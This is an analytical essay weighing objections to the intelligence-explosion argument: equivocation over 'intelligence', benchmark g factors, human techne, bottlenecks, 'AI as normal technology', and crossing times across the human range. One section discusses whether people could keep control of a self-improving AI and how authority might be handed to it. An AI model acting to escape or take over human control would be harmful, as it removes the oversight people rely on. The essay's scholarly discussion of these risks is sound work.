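*G* is a self-amplifying capacity, meaning that an increase in *G* brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems that have *G*. *H* is a capacity that people care about, and it must be correlated with *G*. If people can create a system with more *G* than they have, *G* will explode, and *H* with it, unless defeaters prevent it. In the original argument, intelligence was both *G* and *H*.

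Let *G* be skill in AI research. Good's chain then runs as before, except that each machine only has to be better at AI research than its designer.

Defining *G* as skill at designing machines makes the proportionality thesis easier to defend, because it largely removes the worry that a more intelligent machine might be no better at designing them. A ceiling or diminishing returns could still stop the growth.

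The difficulty now concerns *H*. Chalmers requires only that *G* "loosely tracks" *H*, meaning that for any level of *H*, however high, some level of *G* guarantees it. Many relationships between *G* and *H* meet this condition. The table shows three invented examples, with human ability set at 1 in each.

| Skill in AI research (*G*) | Science, if it rises 100-fold for every 1,000-fold rise in *G* | Persuasion, if it gains 1 for every tenfold rise in *G* | Persuasion, if it can never exceed 3 |
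|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 4 | 2.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 7 | Just under 3 |

The explosion in AI research is identical in all three cases. In the science column, a hundredfold improvement takes ten generations if *G* doubles each time, compared with seven for *G* itself. In the next column, persuasion has no upper limit, so it meets Chalmers's condition, but reaching 100 times the human level would require *G* to reach 10^99, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In the last column, persuasion does not meet the condition, and machines never become more than three times as persuasive as people.

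Chalmers accepts that the correlation is a substantive open question. He lists the capacities to do science and philosophy, create weapons, bring about world peace and be happy, and notes that many or most of the capacities we care about are not self-amplifying. Those capacities would explode only if they were correlated with one that is.

He weakens the requirement in two ways. The correlation has to hold only for some type of system that people can build, not for all possible minds. And *G* doesn't have to bring *H* itself, only the ability to create systems with *H*. For example, an AI researcher with no talent for persuasion might still build a separate system that is very persuasive. This is plausible, but the builder would probably need data on what changes people's minds, which skill in AI research doesn't automatically provide.

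### The charge of equivocation

Some critics accept that each step of the argument is plausible under some meaning of "intelligence", but deny that any single meaning makes every step plausible. Fodor (2018), in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, finds three meanings in Bostrom's book: the ability to do most or all cognitive tasks that humans can do, a single measurable quantity, and skill at prediction and planning.

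According to Fodor, Bostrom relies on the first meaning when he argues that a superintelligence would be better than people at building AI, since building AI is one of the things humans can do. He needs the second meaning when he argues that intelligence would then grow exponentially, because a growth equation requires a quantity that grows. But if intelligence is a mixture of many abilities, there may be nothing for the loop to increase, and if it is a single quantity, like an IQ score, a machine could have a lot of it and still be useless at building AI.

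Chalmers's version avoids the second half of the dilemma because it starts from skill in AI research. The first half still applies, since AI research is a mixture of skills. A commenter on Fodor's post replied that an AI could improve several variables at once, and a simple example supports this. Suppose AI research consists of writing code and choosing experiments, and that in each generation, each skill rises by 10% of the other's previous level. If coding starts at 1 and choosing experiments at 2, they rise to 1.2 and 2.1, then to 1.41 and 2.22. Neither skill contributes to its own growth, but their total grows by 10% each generation, from 3 to 3.3 to 3.63.

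So exponential growth doesn't require a single variable, but the skills must support one another. Fodor is right that they may have to improve in the right balance, and a necessary skill that doesn't improve could hold back the rest.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, raise a similar objection to the argument that superintelligence threatens human survival. The argument's first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goals, so a brilliant machine might care only about making paperclips. Müller and Cannon think the first premise is about general intelligence, which includes everything humans can think about, while the second is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving given goals. A machine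 with general intelligence could reflect on its goals, as people do, and might give up paperclips. If the premises use different notions of intelligence, the conclusion doesn't follow.

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He grants that a superintelligent paperclip maker could consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. But it would need some standard for "better", and its standard is the number of paperclips. Keeping the old goal is usually better by that standard. He leaves open whether there are objective moral truths that could lead the machine to change its goal.

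The explosion argument survives whoever is right. Müller and Cannon believe that both premises are true when read correctly, and they object only to combining them. They also point out that game-playing programs are already superhuman but operate only within their games, which does raise a problem for explosions. Instrumental skill has to be broad enough to include AI research before it can start the loop, though it doesn't have to include ethics.

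### Ranking minds on one line

A more recent objection is that minds can't be ranked by intelligence at all. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, criticise the "linear model", on which every mind can be placed on a single scale from less to more intelligent. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are many possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to decide how much each should count, so two equally reasonable scoring systems might give the same machine very different scores.

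They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things, worse than people at others, and occasionally prone to mistakes that hardly any human would make. A program that confuses a strawberry with a toy poodle may still be very capable, just as people are capable despite falling for optical illusions. Likewise, a high IQ score doesn't show that a machine has the wider abilities it might suggest in a person.

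Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that a graph of exponential growth needs something on its vertical axis. If minds have no linear order, "it can't be intelligence that grows exponentially". This is a good objection to many popular graphs of the singularity, but a weaker one to Chalmers's version, where the vertical axis shows skill in AI research. That skill also needs a scale, and the choice of scale affects the curve's shape, but measuring one skill is easier than weighing every skill against every other.

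The objection does pose a problem for the argument's endpoint, superintelligence, which involves nearly every cognitive task. Häggström suggests a way to compare minds without weighting their abilities. He calls intelligence multidimensional, and counts one mind as more intelligent than another if it is better on at least one dimension and worse on none. Suppose a person scores 3 in mathematics and 4 in persuasion. A machine that scores 5 in both is more intelligent however the two abilities are weighted. If the machine scores 9 in mathematics and 2 in persuasion, this method ranks neither above the other.

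A machine with a wide enough lead would therefore count as superintelligent even if intelligence has no single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that machines will gain one, because they expect people to stay ahead in some areas for as long as human and machine minds are built differently. How uneven machines' abilities turn out to be depends on how closely those abilities rise together, which researchers can measure in existing models.

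### Do AI test scores share one factor?

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed a single underlying factor, *g*, to explain this. In humans, one factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in scores on a set of tests.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for a similar factor in AI models. (His "G" is a statistical factor, not Chalmers's self-amplifying capacity.) He collected published scores on 14 tests for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, though many scores are missing. He then used principal component analysis to find the weighted average of the scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible.

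Nineteen models had scores on all five of Krakauer's core tests, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. A single factor accounted for 90% of the variation in their scores. This is partly because newer models are better at almost everything. When he subtracted the improvement expected from each model's release date, the figure fell to 77%, which is still higher than is usual in humans. He also cites a study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac, in which one factor accounted for about 66%.

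The "fall" in his title is less certain. The factor accounted for 92% of the variation on the five tests among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and for 77% among those released in the following six months. Krakauer attributes the change to companies specialising their models. But each figure comes from only seven models, and a lower figure of 64%, for later models on four tests, comes from only four models. To check for a second factor, he compared the real data with thousands of random shuffles of the scores on each test. The first factor was much stronger than chance would produce, but he found no second factor that passed the same check.

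Krakauer also reports that once he removes the common factor, most of the remaining correlations are negative. He takes this as evidence of hidden trade-offs, in which models gain one skill at the expense of another. But much of the negative correlation may be an arithmetic result of removing the factor. When five tests contribute almost equally to a factor and the leftover variation is similar across tests, removing the factor forces the remaining correlations to average about −0.25, close to the −0.24 he found.

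Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, found less agreement between tests. They compared models' scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles that Chollet designed to measure intelligence, with their ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. Models that did better on the puzzles did not reliably get better ratings. Puzzle scores also did not predict performance on practical tasks such as answering questions and extracting information from text. Dhar and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure the range of tasks a model does well, without assuming that one hidden capacity explains that range.

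The two results are compatible, because Krakauer's five tests are all fairly academic. Together, the results suggest that some abilities are strongly correlated and others only weakly. This moderately supports the explosion argument if *H* is science, and supports it less if *H* is persuasion. However, none of Krakauer's core tests directly measures persuasion or AI research.

A common factor could also come from the way companies build models. They want models to be good at mathematics, programming and science, so they train them on all three, and more computing power lets them improve all three at once. If AI systems took over the research, they might keep doing this, and gains in AI research would continue to bring gains in other fields. But they might instead train their successors mainly to do AI research, since that is the quickest way to build systems that are even better at it.

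The explosion argument therefore needs this link, but it doesn't need a universal ability. If skill in AI research grew explosively and the link failed, there would be an explosion in *G* without superintelligence, because the resulting machines would be extraordinarily good at building AI but unremarkable at most other things.

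## Does problem-solving ability lie in one mind or in its tools and society?

Good's chain of machines depends most on skill in AI research, which no researcher can exercise with a brain alone. Without other companies' chips and other people's code, a researcher would be just as clever but could not build an AI. Several critics of the intelligence explosion start from this fact and argue that most human problem-solving ability lies outside individual minds, so a better mind would add to it only slowly.

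### The argument from techne

Jebari and Lundborg give a compact version of this objection. In steps, it runs:

1. The cognitive capacity of individual people has changed little over historical time.
2. Human techne, which includes what people can do with tools, has improved considerably.
3. To leave humanity behind, machines would therefore have to surpass human techne and not just human brains.
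4. Techne varies more from person to person than intelligence does.
5. An improving machine has to cross the whole human range, and a wider range takes longer to cross.
6. So if machines surpass human techne, they will probably do so over a long period.

Steps 1, 2, 4 and 6 follow the paper's own summary. Steps 3 and 5 are a reconstruction, but the argument needs something like them, because how much people differ implies nothing about machines without a premise about how a machine moves through the human range.

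IQ scores rose in the twentieth century, as Hanson pointed out to Chalmers, but Roman engineers failed to build aeroplanes because they had no engines, aluminium or calculus, not because they were less intelligent.

Human brains have stayed roughly the same while everything around them changed, so they can't explain the growth in problem-solving ability. But better brains might still make a difference, since we have no historical evidence of what happens when brains improve too. Similarly, if fertiliser and machinery raised a farm's harvest tenfold over two centuries while its soil stayed the same, that wouldn't show whether richer soil would have raised it further.

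The growth of techne can also support the case for an explosion. Early humans made much the same hand axe for hundreds of thousands of years, while only 66 years separate the first powered flight from the first Moon landing. Better tools help people make better tools, so techne itself looks self-amplifying. Someone who expects an explosion can say that tool improvement has sped up enormously while brains stayed the same, and that AI will now add improving minds to the loop. Vinding doubts that runaway growth is coming, but accepts in *When Machines Improve Machines* that the world economy's growth rate has risen rapidly in the past. Whether progress is still accelerating is a separate dispute.

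### A wide range and a long passage

Step 5 has a gap. The time a journey takes depends on both distance and speed, but Jebari and Lundborg's premise about variation gives only the distance.

As an invented example, suppose the most intelligent person has twice the individual cognitive capacity of the least intelligent, and the person with the most techne can do 1,024 times as much as the person with the least. Intelligence then spans one doubling, while techne spans ten.

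| How the machine improves | Time to cross the range of intelligence | Time to cross the range of techne |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every two years | 2 years | 20 years |
| Doubles every month | 1 month | 10 months |
| First doubling takes a year, and each later one takes half as long as the one before | 1 year | Just under 2 years |
| Copies nine doublings' worth of tools and knowledge at once, then doubles every two years | 2 years | 2 years |

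Only the top row shows the slow passage that Jebari and Lundborg expect. In the second row, the range of techne is ten times as wide and takes ten times as long to cross, but ten months is still a fast takeoff. The third row shows the kind of growth that believers in an explosion predict, and there the extra width hardly matters because the later doublings happen so quickly. So the premise about variation can't refute these believers on its own, since it implies a long passage only if one already assumes that the machine improves slowly.

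A better version of the argument would be that the things that make techne vary are slow to acquire. A surgeon at a teaching hospital differs from an equally bright villager who never went to school, but very little of that difference is in their brains.

| What the surgeon has | How she got it | How a machine could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Published medical knowledge | Years of study | Engineers train one system and copy it |
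| Software | She bought it and learned to use it | Almost at once |
| Skills that nobody has written down | Practice under older surgeons | Practice, after which every copy has them |
| An operating theatre | The hospital built it | Someone has to build or lend one |
| Money | She earned or borrowed it | It earns money, or an owner supplies it |
| A licence and her patients' trust | Exams and a good record | Only if people grant them |

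People acquire knowledge slowly, and it dies with them. In MIRI's reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky complains that every new human has to start from scratch, whereas a machine could copy and paste knowledge. If most of the variation in techne comes from schooling and access to information, most of what causes that variation would not delay a machine.

A machine that thinks a thousand times faster doesn't get laboratories, money, trust or authority a thousand times sooner. A laboratory still has to be built, and a reputation for reliability takes time because people want to watch what happens. If these resources account for most of the range in problem-solving ability, Jebari and Lundborg are probably right that the transition would be long.

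There may not be a single path from villager to surgeon, however. A large language model has read more medicine than any surgeon before anyone uses it to treat a patient, but it has no hands and no licence. Step 5 doesn't fit a system that starts far ahead in published knowledge but lacks these other things a surgeon needs.

The mixture also differs from one field to another. Surgery depends heavily on things that machines can't copy. AI research depends on some of them, mainly chips, electricity and time for experiments, but a program can propose a better training method without a licence or a rapport with patients. The argument from techne is therefore much stronger against the claim that machines would soon outdo humanity at everything than against the claim that a self-improvement loop could start and run quickly inside an AI company.

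### Brains, bodies and civilisation

Chollet goes further than Jebari and Lundborg. In passages MIRI quotes from his essay, he argues that human intelligence is mostly "externalized", held in books, computers, mathematics and institutions, and that our surroundings limit us more than our brains do. As evidence, he says that children who grow up in the wild never learn a language properly, and that people with exceptionally high IQs don't go on to solve the world's major problems. He adds that a gifted person born ten thousand years ago, with no writing and a language of fewer than 5,000 words, had few tools for using that talent.

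He concludes that building a superhuman AI takes a whole civilisation, and that such an AI could no more build its successor than one person could build an AI alone.

The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen made a related objection in a 2012 commentary on Chalmers. He argued that intelligence depends on a rich, constant exchange with the world through senses and action, so a closed system could never reach superhuman ability by thinking alone. He expected superhuman intelligence to emerge instead from a network of people, computers and other technology, which he called the "global brain".

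Yudkowsky answers that neither he nor Bostrom supposed that a mind could solve problems without an environment. He agrees that any learner needs some experience, but says Chollet's argument doesn't establish whether that means three days or three decades. This seems right, and it applies to Heylighen's argument as well. An AI with cameras, laboratory robots and an internet connection is not a closed system, and needing contact with the world slows it only to the extent that the contact is slow.

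Children who grew up in the wild are also weak evidence for Chollet's view. Sight develops badly in animals raised in darkness, and Yudkowsky attributes this to a lack of selection pressure for eyes and brains that could develop without light, since light was always present. Human children likewise always had company. Their need for it is a result of how people happened to evolve, and engineers needn't build machines the same way.

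Yudkowsky's main reply is that a chimpanzee is also one part of a larger system, with a body, a habitat and a troop. If being part of such a system were enough to stop a better brain from making much difference, humans could not have become so much more capable than chimpanzees. He adds that human geniuses are a poor guide to what larger differences between brains would do, because all humans have nearly the same brain, and even Einstein's was not a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than other people's.

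This refutes the claim that individual cognitive capacity makes little difference to what a species can eventually do, but not the claim that the difference takes a long time to appear. People with brains much like ours lived for perhaps 300,000 years, nearly all of it with stone tools, before anyone walked on the Moon. The decisive human advantage may have been the ability to learn from one another, which let knowledge build up over generations. Machines that learn from human text already share in that advantage, and there may be no further advantage of the same size to gain, though nobody knows.

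### Go and chess

Yudkowsky's other examples come from board games, where machines have surpassed a large body of human knowledge.

People learn Go from teachers and records of old games, and not even the most talented person could work out all of that knowledge alone and then beat a professional. The first version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, also learned from human games. AlphaGo Zero came less than two years later. It started with the rules, played against itself, and was far better than any human within three days.

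So a single system can sometimes get much further on a problem than civilisation has. In Go, a machine could do without the knowledge that Chollet locates in society. Yudkowsky asks why the same shouldn't be true of scientific research, and says he knows of no theorem that rules it out.

Research will probably be harder, though, because results often take longer to arrive. The rules of Go are exact and every game has a clear winner, so a program can play millions of games in a few days and learn from each one. A medical researcher may wait years to find out whether a treatment worked. AI research is in between, since a test of new code can take seconds and a large training run can take months.

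AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, became superhuman at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with less than a day's practice at each. Vinding argues that engineers had already spent decades developing the hardware and years developing the algorithm, so he objects to describing this as progress from nothing to superhuman in a day. AlphaZero could also be beaten, as it won 60 games and lost 40 at Go. At chess, it won 28 games and drew 72 against the program Stockfish, which was a year-old version running on hardware that didn't suit it.

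Vinding is right about who deserves the credit, but the decades of preparation came before the program's playing strength reached the human range, and it then passed through that range very quickly. Researchers have measured how typical this is of other tasks.

Neither program designed its own successor; DeepMind's staff did. Yudkowsky himself says the rapid gains at Go involved nothing he would call a self-improving AI. AlphaGo Zero is therefore good evidence that a machine can quickly overtake accumulated human knowledge, but it provides no evidence that such a machine then starts a loop of self-improvement.

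In the chess example, Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, played one game in 1999 against thousands of people who discussed their moves on an online forum, with four strong players advising them. Kasparov won. Yudkowsky concludes that human minds combine inefficiently, probably because speech connects them so slowly.

Kasparov's win disproves the idea that a group must be better than any one of its members. But chess suits the lone player unusually well, because a single bad move can lose the game and a crowd has to agree on each move. Designing a microprocessor is easier to divide, because one team can work on memory while another works on arithmetic. Kasparov also depended on his society, having grown up with Soviet trainers and a library of other people's games. His win shows that one well-taught person can beat a badly organised crowd, which is consistent with most of Chollet's point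 about teaching.

### Companies that already improve themselves

If ability lies in teams and tools, self-improving superhuman intelligences may already exist. The software engineer Ramez Naam argued this in 2010, in a passage that Vinding quotes. Naam's example was Intel, which designs its chips with large teams of people and computers. Faster chips speed up the design computers, which allows better simulations and lets the software take over more of the engineers' work. This helps Intel design the next generation of chips.

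Naam observed slowing growth, not an explosion, at large technology companies. Google's revenue, staff and servers were all growing more slowly in percentage terms, and Intel and most of the others had slowed as well. He thinks positive feedback is common but other forces usually hold it back.

Chollet draws the same lesson from factory robots that build better robots and from investors who reinvest their profits. Yudkowsky regards this as a fallacy he calls "precedented, therefore harmless". Governments have kept hydrogen bombs, which release energy by fusion, under control, but it would be foolish to conclude that governments could also control a supernova. Feedback loops with the same form can run at very different speeds, as compound interest and neutrons multiplying in a bomb do.

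Yudkowsky shows that the existence of earlier loops doesn't mean this one will be mild, but Naam's question about what slowed the earlier loops is still open. A rough calculation helps to answer it. Suppose a new chip takes 48 months, made up of 30 months of thinking by engineers, 10 months of computer simulations, and 8 months of making and testing the chip in factories.

| | Thinking | Simulation | Making and testing | Total |
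|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 30 months | 10 months | 8 months | 48 months |
| Simulation ten times faster | 30 | 1 | 8 | 39 months |
| Thinking ten times faster as well | 3 | 1 | 8 | 12 months |
| Both a thousand times faster | 0.03 | 0.01 | 8 | About 8 months |

Intel's loop resembles the second row. Its computers improved, but its engineers still thought at human speed, so their thinking took up most of the time. An AI that did the engineers' thinking would move the company to the third row, so the mildness of the old loop is weak evidence about the new one. But the total can't fall below eight months unless the AI also finds a faster way to make and test chips, so Naam and Vinding are right that another bottleneck takes over.

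The disagreement is about how much of the work would not speed up. Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster, with access to computers but no new physical experiments, progress might be fifty times faster. He allows for some loss because they would have to run smaller tests that finish sooner, but he gives no measurement to support the estimate. By the table's arithmetic, a fiftyfold gain means that only about 2% of present research time does not shrink. If that share were 10%, progress could be at most ten times faster.

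Vinding thinks the bottlenecks would arrive soon. Even with a million times as many agents writing software, he argues, the supply of hardware and energy would limit progress, and the AI loop could then advance only as the whole economy grew. If everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, he adds, their cars would go no faster and their power stations would produce no more energy. Smarter people could improve these machines, but many already reach 15 to 40% of the maximum efficiency that physics allows, so their efficiency could double only once or twice.

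Engines and power stations face a real and low limit on how much they can get out of their fuel, but computers are much further from their physical limits. The fuel limit also doesn't restrict the number of machines. Vinding correctly replies that building more of them takes energy and existing equipment too. This makes expansion slow at first, but it doesn't show that expansion will stay slow.

Yudkowsky suggests how an AI could come to have little need of the human economy. If it could work out which molecules fold into which shapes, it might design its own biological machinery and use that to build von Neumann machines, which copy themselves from raw materials. Since he wrote that, researchers have built AI systems that design new proteins, but laboratories still have to make and test the proteins. His suggestion shows that dependence on human industry need not be permanent, but it gives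 very little indication of how long the dependence would last, which is the point in dispute.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue more broadly for gradual change in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". Like Jebari and Lundborg, they observe that modern people are biologically very similar to ancient people and get their power from knowledge and tools. They expect AI to be another such tool and to change society over decades.

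Their reason is that a technology has to pass through several stages before it changes much. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review recent work, gives an example. A company creates a better language model (invention), someone uses it to make a better legal research tool (innovation), and then law firms have to adopt the tool in large numbers (diffusion). Narayanan and Kapoor counted most generative AI advances as invention, with a little innovation, and thought diffusion was still a distant goal.

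The word "normal" is slightly misleading here. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their follow-up to the essay, explains that they don't mean AI will be mundane or predictable. Cars and social media were normal technologies too, and hardly anyone foresaw their effects on society.

According to *Understanding AI as a social technology*, the journalist Ezra Klein uses Narayanan and Kapoor's essay and a scenario called AI 2027 to represent two opposite visions of the coming years. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors wrote the scenario, in which superhuman AI soon threatens to push humanity aside. The group behind the scenario, the AI Futures Project, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group mainly argues that AI will begin recursively improving itself within two to ten years, and that the resulting models will be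 so capable that arguments about what AI can't do will no longer matter.

The answer works well against one part of the essay, the argument about slow diffusion. Diffusion is slow because millions of people and firms have to change their habits. An AI company that uses its own models for research doesn't have to wait for them, because it invents the model, builds the tool and adopts it itself. Slow adoption in the rest of the economy is therefore compatible with a fast loop inside the company.

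It works less well as a reply to the whole essay, because it assumes what the other side denies. If the loop runs into a shortage of chips or slow experiments, the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe will matter. Even a very capable model from such a loop would need hospitals, courts and factories to let it act, or some way of doing without them. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 forum post, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, which may be right but isn't evidence about the essay's claims.

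### Would a long passage keep people in control?

Jebari and Lundborg think the constraints on an intelligence explosion imply that human organisations could control AI. They recommend working on ways to control it instead of on strategies that assume control is impossible.

A long transition would help. Over thirty years, engineers could watch several generations of systems fail in small ways and repair the faults, courts could decide who pays for the damage, and legislatures could pass a bad law and then replace it with a better one. Three months would be too short for any of this. Organisations would also get better tools, including AI systems that check other AI systems, so their own techne would rise along with the machines'. How much this helps depends on how reliable the checking systems are.

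But people may not use the time they have. Climate scientists explained the danger of carbon emissions decades ago, and emissions kept rising. People can lose control of a gradual process because no single year seems urgent, or because whoever stops first loses money to a competitor.

The strongest argument that people can keep control of AI is that it needs laboratories, money and legal authority. A machine can't copy these, so it has to get them from people, who can refuse but can also agree. If an AI manages a company's investments better than the staff do, the owners have a reason to let it, and a stronger one once their rivals have done the same. One signature can transfer authority that took a century to build up. A thirty-year transition would give people more time both to set up safeguards and to hand over control.

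The premise that techne varies widely between people raises a further difficulty, because it surely varies widely between organisations too. A machine that needed decades to surpass the most capable government would surpass a town council or a small regulator much sooner. A slow transition might leave the strongest organisations in control for a long time while weaker ones lost it early, and the strongest would not necessarily be the ones supervising AI.

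In *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, Jebari and Lundborg (2020) add that a specialised system such as AlphaZero can't become a general agent by improving itself, because new desires have to come from existing ones or from an outside influence. *Reply to Jebari and Lundborg on artificial superintelligence* objects that training is such an influence and can give a system new desires, so general agency might appear without anyone intending it.

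Jebari and Lundborg conclude that organisations *could* control AI, and a long transition makes that more plausible. It gives less reason to neglect the alternatives, because someone who accepted the whole argument from techne but still saw a one-in-five chance of a fast takeoff would want some protection that doesn't depend on people having decades to react.

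## How quickly do machines pass from the weakest to the strongest human performance?

Jebari and Lundborg expect machines to spend a long time overtaking people, because human techne varies so widely. Yudkowsky and Bostrom predicted nearly the opposite for intelligence. They argued that the difference between a dull person and Einstein is tiny on the full scale of possible minds, so an AI that reached the bottom of the human range would soon pass the top.

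### The village idiot and Einstein

In *My Childhood Role Model*, a 2008 essay in the online collection Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky contrasts two diagrams of intelligence. The first shows how intelligence looks in everyday life, as a line with the "village idiot" at the left end and Einstein at the right. The second puts a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein near the left end of a line that extends far beyond them. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the second diagram at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right".

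Yudkowsky's main reason is that all human brains share a design. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, with perhaps some minor genetic differences. In his reply to Chollet, published by MIRI, he adds an argument from genetics. Suppose a complex mental ability needs ten genes working together, and half the population carries each gene. Only one person in 1,024 would have all ten, which is too rare for natural selection to favour the genes strongly. Complex mental machinery therefore has to be nearly universal in a species, so a genius can't have a whole working part that other people lack.

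Brain size offers a rough check on the diagram. The standard deviation of human brain size is about 10%. It takes about 12 increases of 10% to get from a chimpanzee's brain size to a human's, and about 74 to get from a mouse's number of neurons to a human's. Nearly all people fall within six such steps of each other. This range is small compared with the distance from mouse to human, but about half the distance from chimpanzee to human. Brain size is also only weakly related to IQ, so it can't explain much of the difference between Einstein and other people.

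The 2008 essay was about distances between designs, not how long engineers would take to cover them. Bostrom made the prediction about speed in a 2015 talk, quoted at length by Haas (2015), in *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* He expected many years of hard work to produce an AI at the level of a mouse, many more to reach a chimpanzee, and more again to reach the village idiot. "A few moments later", AI would be beyond the physicist Ed Witten. Bostrom had already followed Yudkowsky on this point in his 2014 book, as Brundage (2015) notes in *Taking superintelligence seriously*.

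### Geniuses and broken rocket cars

Chollet, by contrast, infers that a superhuman brain would not achieve much more than a smart person, since people with exceptionally high IQs don't solve the world's major problems.

Yudkowsky quotes Scott Aaronson's response, "von Neumann? Newton? Einstein?", but gives a more careful answer himself. Even if a brain 100 times the size of the mathematician John von Neumann's, thinking a million times faster, could achieve enormous things, von Neumann himself would have been no more impressive than he was. We therefore can't infer from his career whether such a brain could achieve them. By Chollet's reasoning, a chimpanzee could conclude that no human will walk on the Moon because even the cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets.

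Yudkowsky is right that the best humans don't mark a limit for machines, but human variation is an equally poor guide to how fast machines will improve. Katja Grace, a researcher at the AI Impacts project, argues this in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015). She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look almost identical, though some reach hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. An inventor whose own car is slightly slower than the worst of them might expect it to soon be as fast as the best, because the cars are so similar.

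She would be wrong, because the slow cars are rocket cars with something broken, such as a fuel tank. Unlike her car, they already contain almost all the design work that makes the others fast. In Grace's example, fixing a slow rocket car takes an afternoon of tinkering, while making her car as fast as the others takes two centuries.

People may differ in intelligence for a similar reason. Harmful mutations appear in every generation and natural selection takes time to remove them, so people would vary no matter how hard it was to design a better brain. Grace also points out that a dead person's brain closely resembles a living one, yet when AI outperformed dead brains years ago, this was no sign that it was about to outperform living ones.

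Her argument removes a reason to expect a fast crossing, but it doesn't show that the crossing would be slow. Knowing more about why people differ would help. According to AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, if people became much cleverer by spending more energy on thought, that would be evidence that making an AI larger would also have big effects.

AI Impacts thinks the human range is wide when measured by performance. Its evidence includes a 1957 finding that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones, and a Putnam mathematics competition in which a third of the entrants scored zero while someone scored 100. AI Impacts accepts that training and opportunity account for some of this variation, so it isn't a clean measure of individual cognitive capacity. But a machine that replaces a researcher has to match all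 of the researcher's performance, including the part that comes from training and opportunity.

### Decades of draughts, chess and Go

AI Impacts collected the historical dates in this table, which show how long machines have taken to cross the human range on particular tasks.

| Task | Lower level | Upper level | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| English draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | World champion, 1994 | About 38 years |
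| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the best human, 2006 | About 49 years |
| Go | Already above beginner, 1987 | Best human, 2017 | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner | High professional | About 20 years |
| Jeopardy! | Weaker champion | Above the best champion, 2011 | 2 or 3 years, for part of the range |
| Classifying photographs | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 years |

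Chess has the best scale for measuring this because Elo ratings are based on results. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the crossing at 49 years, from a program rated around 800, a beginner's level, in 1957 to Rybka, rated 2,902, in 2006. Ending the period with Deep Blue's 1997 win over Kasparov gives 40 years, but winning one match doesn't prove that a program is the stronger player overall. Programs kept improving after 2006, and by 2020 the best was rated 3,558, far above any person.

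The draughts figure is less certain because AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) describes its data as somewhat unreliable, and because the program Chinook became champion without winning a game in the deciding match. Chinook drew six games with Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because he had pancreatic cancer.

In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) found no firm date when programs reached beginner level, only signs that they had passed it by 1987, so the 30-year crossing time is a minimum. AlphaGo Zero's three days of self-play don't count as a crossing time because they came after decades of work on Go programs. For the strategy game StarCraft, AI Impacts (2020) measures progress only up to high professional level, so the full crossing would take longer than 20 years.

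Photographs look like the exception, partly because the human standard was so low. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) bases its "untrained" level on five people, whose median accuracy was 81%, and its "trained" level on one expert, who made errors on 5.1% of the images. The best program's error rate fell from 15.3% in 2012 to about 4.5% in 2015, just low enough to beat the expert. Hardly anyone practises classifying photographs as seriously as grandmasters practise chess, so a real champion might have stayed ahead of the programs for longer.

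Machines may have crossed the human range quickly in many tasks without anyone recording it. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a later attempt to measure more of these crossings, found that researchers sometimes test a program only against experts, which leaves no record of when it passed the average person. Most of the well-documented cases are board games, and AI Impacts admits that they may be unusual. Even so, machines took decades to go from beginner to champion in all three board games, much longer than Bostrom's train metaphor suggests.

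### Language models and mathematics

Language models have been much quicker in mathematics. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, recalls that a few years ago people mocked the best models because they couldn't reliably multiply numbers. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, matching the best school pupils in the world. Sixteen months later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

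Scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems from the research group Epoch AI, rose just as steeply. When Tier 4, the research-level part, launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！* by the Chinese outlet QbitAI (2026). In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！* (Li Shuiqing, 2026). OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, rounds this to 98%. Later that month, QbitAI reported, the model solved the only Tier 4 problem still unsolved by any AI.

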